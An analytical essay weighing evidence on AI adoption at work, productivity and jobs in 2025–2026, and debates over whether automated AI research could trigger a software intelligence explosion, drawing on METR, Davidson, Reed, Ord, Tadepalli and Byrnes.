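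The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027 and includes Alexander, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group mainly objects that AI will soon improve itself enough to make today's limits irrelevant, but it also argues that AI is already spreading quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to hospitals and courts, which mostly use decades-old statistical methods to predict illness or crime. AI Futures replies that these are the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital takes years to buy a prediction tool because administrators, technicians and doctors all have to agree, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a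 year.

Narayanan and Kapoor object in their guide that such figures mix risky uses with mundane ones. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that people often don't use what companies have released. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

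Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the stronger case on the facts about 2025. Neither the 76% nor the 12% figure measures how many medical decisions AI changed, but a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot is still making the decision. AI Futures has a good answer to the objection that people use AI for only a small part of their time. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has transformed shopping.

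The group's argument about generality is more important for human-level AI. A hospital has to adapt to a sepsis predictor, but it already knows how to work with people. The more an AI resembles a colleague, the less the hospital has to change to use it, much as a lawyer can hand work to a new paralegal without redesigning the firm. Some of the reorganisation would then be unnecessary, rather than just faster. It would still be unclear who is to blame when the AI makes a mistake, because an AI can't lose a medical licence.

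AI Futures also disputes the claim that feedback from real use must be slow. Like Patel, the group compares driverless cars with teenagers learning to drive. It blames the cars' slow progress on poor sample efficiency, which could improve, and it sees no reason why that improvement should stop at the human level. In the example of the dental start-up, a better learner might need one round of trials instead of five. But even a perfect learner would have to wait for slow events, such as the verdict on a disputed claim that takes a year to reach court.

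Finally, the group cares most about adoption by governments, armed forces and AI companies, whose own use of AI could speed up AI research. Most other firms could adopt AI slowly without affecting that part of its forecast.

### When one firm forces its rivals to follow

AI can spread even if most firms don't want it, as long as some of their competitors do. Suppose every insurer in a market charges $100 to handle a claim, which costs it $95, including $60 of wages. One insurer replaces half of that labour with an AI that costs $5 per claim. Its cost falls to $70, so it can cut its price to $90 and still make $20 on each claim. Its rivals would lose $5 per claim at that price, so they have to copy it or lose their customers.

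Today's AI puts almost no pressure of this kind on firms. If it saves 2.2% of working hours, it saves the insurer about $1.30 a claim, and a rival with a $5 margin can ignore that for years. Firms' slow response to a $1.30 saving is weak evidence of how they would respond to a $25 saving.

*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a piece by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argues that people wrongly assume AI's ability to improve itself will accelerate its adoption. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described new firms destroying old ones. A new insurer that builds everything around AI has no old departments to reorganise, so the delay then depends on how fast new firms can grow.

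That could still take a while. A newcomer with 0.1% of the market that doubled its share every year would need nine years to reach half. Twenty such newcomers would together reach half in less than five years. Online shops had a cost advantage and no old stores to close, but about thirty years after Amazon opened, they had only around a sixth of American retail sales. An AI accountancy firm might grow faster, because it would mainly need chips, while online shops needed warehouses and delivery vans.

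The pressure is also weaker where customers can't easily leave. A patient having a heart attack doesn't compare prices, and a town has only one planning office. Government, schools and hospitals employ a large share of knowledge workers, and many of them could keep working as they do now long after private accountants have lost their jobs.

### AI at work in 2026

Economists told US Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh that firms, not the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They were speaking at a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, and described current use as "wide but shallow". They also warned that white-collar workers might suffer a "China shock", a reference to the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, which devastated some towns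 and hardly affected others.

Others at the conference were more excited. Technology executives described major productivity gains, and the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic effect (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Warsh said that AI might speed up innovation and keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). He also said that returns on AI investment might disappoint and cause a slowdown.

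The best evidence for "wide but shallow" is the St. Louis Fed working paper by Bick and colleagues. For most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do the work use AI for it. The data come from a national online survey that has run since 2020 and has included questions about AI since August 2024. The task questions, which draw on a government database of what each occupation involves, ran in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026.

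These workers can all buy the same models, so differences in what AI can do don't explain why one bookkeeper uses it and the next doesn't. Standard measures of how well AI suits an occupation explain only 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the measure. Clerical workers in general, not only medical secretaries, use AI less than these measures predict, and workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs use it more. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since it suggests that rules and habits hold back much of the use that is already possible.

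Records of chatbot conversations can give different results. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fall under editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include this task. Without information about users' jobs, software can barely distinguish a lawyer editing a contract from a nurse editing a report. Bick and colleagues therefore distrust estimates that use such records to measure AI's effect on particular occupations.

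The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Under 4% said yes in autumn 2023, about 9% in mid-2025, and about 18% at the end of 2025. Part of the last increase comes from a change in wording, because the bureau had by then broadened the question from producing goods or services to any business function. Official business surveys also count firms rather than workers, so a firm with a thousand employees can answer yes when only ten of them use AI.

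None of this measures work that AI does alone. The 45% of American workers who use AI for their jobs include people who rarely use it, and the euro-area survey found that fewer than half of weekly users used AI every day. Even heavy users usually still choose the task and check the result. Surveys of workers would also miss full automation. If an insurer's invoice clerk left and an AI took over all the invoices, no one would be left to report those hours. Some of the clearest figures on unaided work come from OpenAI, whose agents finish nearly half of certain research tasks alone, but an AI company isn't a typical employer.

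### Productivity and jobs

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. In the year to early 2026, the share of working hours that AI saves rose by 0.6 percentage points. If workers had used all of that time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.6% to productivity, a little over a quarter of a normal year's growth. They probably used only some of it that way, so the effect would be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects productivity.

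The economist Jason Furman sees early signs of a small increase from AI, but calls the evidence debatable, EconoTimes reports. He is more confident that data-centre construction and rising share prices have supported demand. The two effects are easy to confuse because a new data centre adds to economic growth while builders are working on it, even if nobody ever uses the chips inside.

The evidence on jobs is mixed too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*,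 November 2026). If firms are already replacing people with AI, they seem to be doing it mostly by leaving jobs unfilled, which is also how a slow reorganisation would begin.

### Competence and coordination

Adoption may not stay gradual. According to EconoTimes, Alex Imas and co-authors propose that AI's economic effects depend on two thresholds. The first is competence at individual tasks, such as writing or coding. Once AI passes it, people hand over some of their tasks to AI, and wages and prices change gradually, but industries keep roughly the same structure. The second is coordination within firms. If AI agents become good enough at working together, firms could grow in new ways, and employment, wages and the dominance of large companies could change abruptly.

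A simple calculation shows why coordination could have a sudden effect. Suppose settling a complicated claim takes 20 steps, each using the result of the one before, and a mistake in any step ruins the claim.

| Reliability of each step | Claims settled correctly |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, the insurer needs people to check nearly everything, so AI remains a tool that employees use for separate tasks. If accuracy rose by about five percentage points, to 99.9%, the insurer could let AI run the whole process and check only a sample of its work. The change would be smoother across the economy, because a five-step process could be automated earlier than a hundred-step one.

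AI in late 2026 appears to be well past the first threshold in many tasks and short of the second in most firms. EconoTimes describes projects the business professor Ethan Mollick carried out with Claude Fable 5.2, in which AI critics and fact-checkers reviewed the work. These reviewers found errors and proposed fixes, but none noticed whether the work as a whole was too long or dull, so Mollick had to judge that himself. A firm made of such agents would still need a manager to read the final report.

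Under Imas's distinction, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about 2026 but wrong about later years. Firms would still have to reorganise, because even one run mostly by AI agents would have customers and regulators who expect to deal with a person, and contracts written on the same assumption.

### From today's tools to human-level AI

The data from 2026 show that many people will try a useful tool within a few years, and that most will use it for only a small part of their work. They also show large differences between people with access to the same models. These are good reasons to doubt that firms will use every new ability as soon as it is released.

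Adoption has still been faster than it looked when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They cited an estimate that people used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, and the figure for 2026 is 6.3%. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the blog How to Think About Technology, calls AI adoption so normal that it is boring. That may be true, but *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI normal. A technology that will later replace employees could easily spend its first years helping them with small tasks such as writing emails.

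Extending the current trend gives a rough idea of what would happen if AI stayed a tool. The ratio of hours that AI saves to all other working hours grew by about 38% in the year to early 2026. At that rate, AI would save half of all working hours in a little under twelve years. This estimate rests on only two survey results, and it assumes that firms would treat an AI that can do the whole job the way they now treat one that drafts emails.

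## Self-improving software first, the wider economy afterwards

AI may not stay a tool for those twelve years. Davidson and the AI Futures Project expect it to take over the work of improving AI and get better very quickly inside a few companies' data centres before it learns the rest of the economy's jobs, such as bookkeeping and settling claims. Most firms could still be adapting to today's models when far more capable ones arrive.

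### Why AI research would come first

In Forethought, Davidson expects companies to go on improving AI much as they do now until it matches humans at AI research. He then expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Software here means everything that goes into AI besides chips, including training methods, data and code. Finally, he expects AI to learn thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs.

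AI 2027 describes the same order of events at a faster pace. As Transformer summarises it, AI automates its own research and within months develops a way of learning as efficient as a person's. It then learns new fields mostly from data it has produced itself. Less than a year after automating research, it can transform the world.

There are practical reasons to expect AI research to be automated first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Davidson co-wrote, that AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know this work better than any other. If a model is bad at designing experiments, the company can study its failures in-house, without needing an outside company, such as an insurer, to share its files. A better training method can also be put into use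 almost at once, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

Even so, a shortage of data could delay the automation of research. Davidson notes that there is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that shows research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to build training environments for most parts of a researcher's job.

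Davidson thinks that as soon as AIs reach parity with people, the two together might get perhaps ten times as much done as the people alone, because they are good at different things.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

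The estimate is based mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was.

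METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of this. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

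It matters how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because progress has sped up before without AI researchers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a similar index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started building reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the doubling at Anthropic comes on top of that earlier speedup.

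Anthropic had been more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company publicly reported in August a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

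Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead estimates how much of the research AI leads. As Tadepalli (2026) describes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. By these ratings, AI carried out 26% of the work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

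That share is too small to double the pace by itself. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took people as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. So if Anthropic's and METR's figures are both right, much of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Code output is an even worse guide to the pace of research. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large rise in code output implies a much smaller rise in research speed. A researcher who spent half her time coding and half choosing experiments and reading results can at most double her pace, even if coding now takes her no time. The rest of the extra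 code goes into trying ideas that weren't worth trying when coding took longer.

OpenAI counts the tasks its agents finish. Their success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. It would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks suit them, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers began handing over harder tasks.

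Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited one model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

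Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models, or promoting them. But both statements could be true of the same period. If improvements become harder to find each year and AI's help grows just fast enough to compensate, AI will be doing a lot of the research while progress continues at its old speed.

### The arithmetic of an explosion

Better software does more research on the same chips, but each improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. The balance between these two effects is measured by *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles.

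If *r* = 1.2, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for software to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But if research effort grows in proportion to software, each doubling also doubles the speed of research, so the next doubling takes about 0.89 times (1.78 ÷ 2) as long as the last.

In general, each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 0.6, the factor is about 1.59, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. With *r* = 1, all doublings take the same time.

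For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The two values of *r* then lead to very different futures:

| Doubling | Time it takes if *r* = 1.2 | Time it takes if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 4.0 months | 7.1 months |
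| 3rd | 3.6 months | 11 months |
| 5th | 2.8 months | 29 months |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 24 years |
| All ten | 28 months | 64 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If *r* stayed at 1.2 for ever, infinitely many doublings would happen within about 41 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

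Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with averages from three fields of AI research. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

Their figure depends on an estimate that doubling the research effort more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the speed, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the effort only doubled the speed, with *r* unchanged at about 1.4, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

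### Estimating *r* from past progress

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, estimates that the efficiency of running AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives *r* = 1.07.

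Other estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. All of them are very uncertain. In one of the three fields that Chan and colleagues use, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7, which includes the values in both columns of the table.

Research effort is hard to measure. The study behind Chan and colleagues' figures counts the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful. If the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted, the estimate of *r* will be wrong.

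The estimates could be too low. Most cover only the early stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and leave out improvements in reinforcement learning and in the tools models use. Chan and colleagues also point out that a smarter AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### Fixed chips

The most serious reason to think the estimates are too high is that companies made their efficiency gains while their computing power was growing very fast. In his Forethought essay, Davidson supposes that algorithms would have improved half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. Halving that rate also halves *r*, so an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and an explosion that would take 28 months becomes a slowdown lasting decades. He wrote that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

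The problem comes from algorithms that work better at a larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new design that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient for a small model but four times as efficient for a model trained with 100,000 times as much compute. A company that discovered the design early and then bought many more chips would record a fourfold gain. During a software intelligence explosion, the company wouldn't get the extra chips, so it would miss most of that gain.

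But he now thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods appear about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the extra chips, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, in which case the true gain would be 2.5-fold.

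Growth of 2.5-fold is only about three-quarters as many doublings as 3.3-fold growth, so the correction would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9. With these numbers, an effect that Davidson considers small would turn acceleration into slowdown. His reassurance applies to the companies' own measurements, but published estimates of *r* often cover many years, during which compute grew enormously, so they may need a larger correction.

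A fixed supply of chips also limits the number of experiments. If a useful test of an idea takes 1% of a company's research chips for a week, the company can run 5,200 tests a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or ten million AI workers. Better researchers would choose better tests, and more efficient software might reduce the compute each test needs. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion looks impossible if experiments need ever more compute as the best models grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need this, because researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments how a method will work at a large scale.

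In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations each, at most a few times the estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Companies can evidently make large improvements without vastly larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and an explosion would have to happen without more of it.

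Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. If outsiders have increasingly overestimated the compute, they have underestimated how much the algorithms improved, and their estimates of *r* are too low.

### The paradigm tax

An AI that matches human researchers will have learned much of what it knows from human writing, such as the many posts and tutorials about the transformer. But when it invents something better than the transformer, there will be no such writing for it to learn from. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax. After a few large discoveries, the AI could even fall back below the level of human researchers, because it would understand its own inventions less well than it understood the human ones.

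Having the AI write up its discovery for the next model to read would help only a little, because today's models can't learn a concept well from a handful of papers. The AI would have to produce the equivalent of all those tutorials, forum answers and working programs, which takes time and compute. Companies could also reduce the tax by finding training methods that need fewer examples. Or they could avoid it by sticking to familiar designs, but then they would miss some of the best ideas.

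Davidson thinks the shortage of papers on each new design would slow the explosion but not stop it accelerating, because the previous design had the same shortage. If the shortage makes every doubling take 50% longer, the doublings in the example with *r* = 1.2 take 6.8 months, then 6.0, then 5.4. Each still takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and all ten take 42 months instead of 28. Once AI learns as efficiently as people do, it needs only a few papers and the delay disappears.

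He makes the same argument about the human-quality ceiling and would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

The argument works only if the tax stays roughly constant. In the example, if the tax grew by more than about 12% with each doubling, the doublings would stop getting shorter. The tax could grow that fast if each new design were stranger than the last and needed a larger library to explain it. Reed is more pessimistic. He told Transformer that an automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms in particular.

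### Waiting for the next model

The table also assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, many improvements have to wait for a new model, and Chan and colleagues note that training one can take three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one cycle of this loop the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he proves that software can't improve without limit in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each generation.

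Even a short fixed wait between models slows progress. If *r* is 1.2 but research speeds up only once every three months, when a new model arrives, the software reaches its tenth doubling after about 39 months instead of 28. Companies could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though such gains would probably run out.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. First, progress would speed up as AI replaced people and the time between AI generations fell. Once that time was as short as it could be, progress would continue at a steady rate, much faster than today's. Eventually the software would approach some limit and progress would slow. A steady rate of several doublings a year would affect the spread of AI through the economy nearly as dramatically as endless acceleration.

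### Data that would settle the value of *r*

Calculations with a single *r* treat a better AI as equivalent to more AIs. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace a great researcher. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip gets done on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the pace of research is limited by how fast people do the tasks that AI can't, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks without increasing the AI workforce.

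An explosion then requires two numbers like *r*, one for efficiency and one for capability, to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

The capability estimate comes from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do 40% of research, one doubling would leave them 16%, and another about 6%. He attributes slightly less than half of this growth to software and the rest to compute. The calculation assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI. Research taste may be an exception, since choosing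 an experiment can take a person only a minute and still be easy to get wrong.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. He doesn't regard this as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would make an explosion less likely.

The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements are most needed. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model combined.

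AI companies could publish most of the missing numbers. They know how much less compute they now need to run a model of a given ability. Davidson wants them to test each year's methods with the previous year's compute. Chan and colleagues ask how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Ord asks for generation times.

OpenAI and Anthropic have started to share some data. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in response. But this measure doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that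 these and other abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, as tests of them become less informative.

Whether *r* is just above or just below 1 matters less in the first few years than one might expect. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 37 months when *r* is 1.07 and 53 months when it is 0.95. Either would be very fast by the standards of most industries. Progress would be much slower if *r* were as low as 0.6, so it matters how much past progress depended on growing compute.

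### From AI research to every other job

After the explosion, a company's AI may be superhuman at AI research but still be unable to process dental claims. Davidson accepts this and agrees with sceptics that a network trained on one task usually does badly at another. A network trained on chess, for example, can't play Go. But the learning algorithm that produced AlphaZero's chess network also produced one that mastered Go when it was trained on Go. Similarly, researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots.

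Davidson's most striking example is people. Evolution shaped human learning for problems like hunting, yet the same brains can learn to read, do abstract mathematics and practise medicine. An AI company would have an advantage over evolution because it could deliberately look for a learning algorithm that transfers to new tasks. It could develop one on mathematics and programming, then test it on a fantasy video game, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. If the algorithm learned all of these quickly, Davidson thinks it would probably learn real jobs quickly too.

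He sees several ways to get such an algorithm. Companies could improve how they train models from scratch, although he isn't sure how much progress they have made on sample efficiency so far. They could also improve how models learn from material they are given while working, which already takes far fewer examples than training does. AI could also generate many artificial examples from a few real ones, or discover an entirely new approach.

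Reed (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI can't get good at most things without practice, and that the material to practise on doesn't exist inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI would keep getting better at its tests, and the company would mistake this for getting better at everything.

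For most jobs, Reed says, the written record contains advice and commentary but not the work itself. Training on it is like teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work. Better sample efficiency doesn't solve the problem, since even a learner that needs a thousandth of the data needs some examples of the work.

Davidson can accept most of this, because in his scenario AI does get real data about each job after the explosion. They disagree about whether a company can tell, before then, that it has found a good learning algorithm. Reed doubts that it could compare two such algorithms without a varied set of real problems to try them on. He points out that even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. He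 argues that simulated customers are an even worse substitute, because nobody knows what people will buy until somebody offers it to them.

Davidson's examples are weaker than they look. Chess and Go have exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice, so AlphaZero's success at both is weak evidence about jobs that have none of these. The transformer did work on images, but people had to collect the images and adapt the design, and it took about three years to compete with the best image models. The human brain is a better example, but, as Reed notes, evolution tested it on real problems for millions of years.

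However, Reed exaggerates how isolated a data centre would be. An AI company employs accountants, lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. The company could train a new learning algorithm to do each of their jobs from a few weeks of examples, and their managers could judge the results. If the algorithm succeeded at twenty very different jobs at the company, that would be good evidence that it could learn an insurance clerk's job, but much weaker evidence that it could learn surgery, farming or warfare.

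Ord raises a related measurement problem. Efficiency could grow explosively while some abilities barely improved, because more computing power doesn't help much when nobody can say what a good answer looks like. Even METR's task lengths could rise towards infinity without the AI becoming superhuman, because that would only require it to stop making mistakes on one kind of computer work.

### A year to learn most jobs

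Davidson guesses that a year after the explosion, AI will have learned to do most of the work in industries where firms compete. That year includes the time needed to gather recordings and other data about each job, and to make the deals that persuade firms to share it. He describes the explosion as compressing many years of progress into about one, and thinks data problems would at most double that time. So AI could do most of the work in these industries two to three years after it matches humans at AI research.

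The estimate is about what AI can learn to do. An AI that has learned to settle claims may not yet be used to settle them, so Alexander's diffusion gap might only begin around the end of Davidson's year. He expects firms with competitors to adopt AI quickly, but he says little about industries without competition.

An explosion would probably remove the shortage of chips. If models need 1,000 tokens a second, the world's chips could run about an eleventh of the AI workers needed to do half of all knowledge work. Between three and four doublings in the efficiency of running AI would close that gap without new chips. But the company would have to stop using its chips for research, and it might prefer to wait if each month of research made its AI much better.

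MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect progress to speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. AI would also have less effect on how long it takes to get permission, because institutions follow their own schedules. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

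Surveys of AI use at work would give little warning of Davidson's scenario, because the use that matters most happens inside a few companies. Insurers and accountants might report only light use of AI until the year it became able to do their jobs. The warning would have to come from measurements like METR's, and Anthropic has shown that a company may want to keep much of that evidence secret.

In Reed's version, AI can't become good at most jobs until people use it in those jobs, so its abilities and adoption have to grow together. Firms with good records of their own work would then have much more bargaining power than they realise. If they refused to share those records, an AI company might start its own insurer or accountancy firm to give its AI practice, and expand through the economy one industry at a time.

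## A new kind of AI that arrives before it is deployed

Davidson and Reed both assume that an AI needs data about a job before it can do the job. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a kind of AI that would work out an unfamiliar job for itself, as a new employee does. He thinks it could go from obscurity to far beyond human ability within two years, and that hardly anyone would use it during that time.

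Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies the brain's learning algorithms as a research fellow at Astera. He hopes that nobody builds such an AI soon, because he expects it to be extremely dangerous. He guesses that more than 95% of his peers in AI safety and governance expect language models, rather than a new kind of AI, to develop smoothly into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

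### Three ways into a new industry

Byrnes describes three views of how AI might come to do industrial design. Many economists expect people to do the research needed to fit AI to the work. Those who expect language models to reach human level, such as Davidson, think AIs will eventually do that research themselves. Byrnes thinks neither people nor AIs will need to do it, because AI will learn the job as people do. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and those who want to become industrial designers learn how.

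In the comments he gives the example of running a restaurant. On the second view, someone would collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners and perhaps build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. A human owner instead starts with what she knows, asks other people, and notices which dishes come back half-eaten.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people also go to school, and that the difference hardly matters if AIs can gather the data and train on it quickly and cheaply. Byrnes answered that such training is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist. Reed makes the same objection to Davidson's scenario, but Byrnes concludes that a different kind of AI will avoid the problem.

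Even a learner like that would have to wait for some things. A new restaurant owner might need two years of evenings to learn what her customers like, and an AI that thinks a hundred times faster would still get only one evening of experience a day. A hundred copies in a hundred restaurants could collect two years of evenings in about a week and pool what they learned, but the AI would already have to be deployed to run those restaurants.

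### Why he thinks such a learner is possible

Byrnes concludes, mainly from evidence about the human brain, that there is a fairly simple method of general learning that nobody has yet worked out. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Like Davidson, he also points out that the human brain can learn work it never evolved to do.

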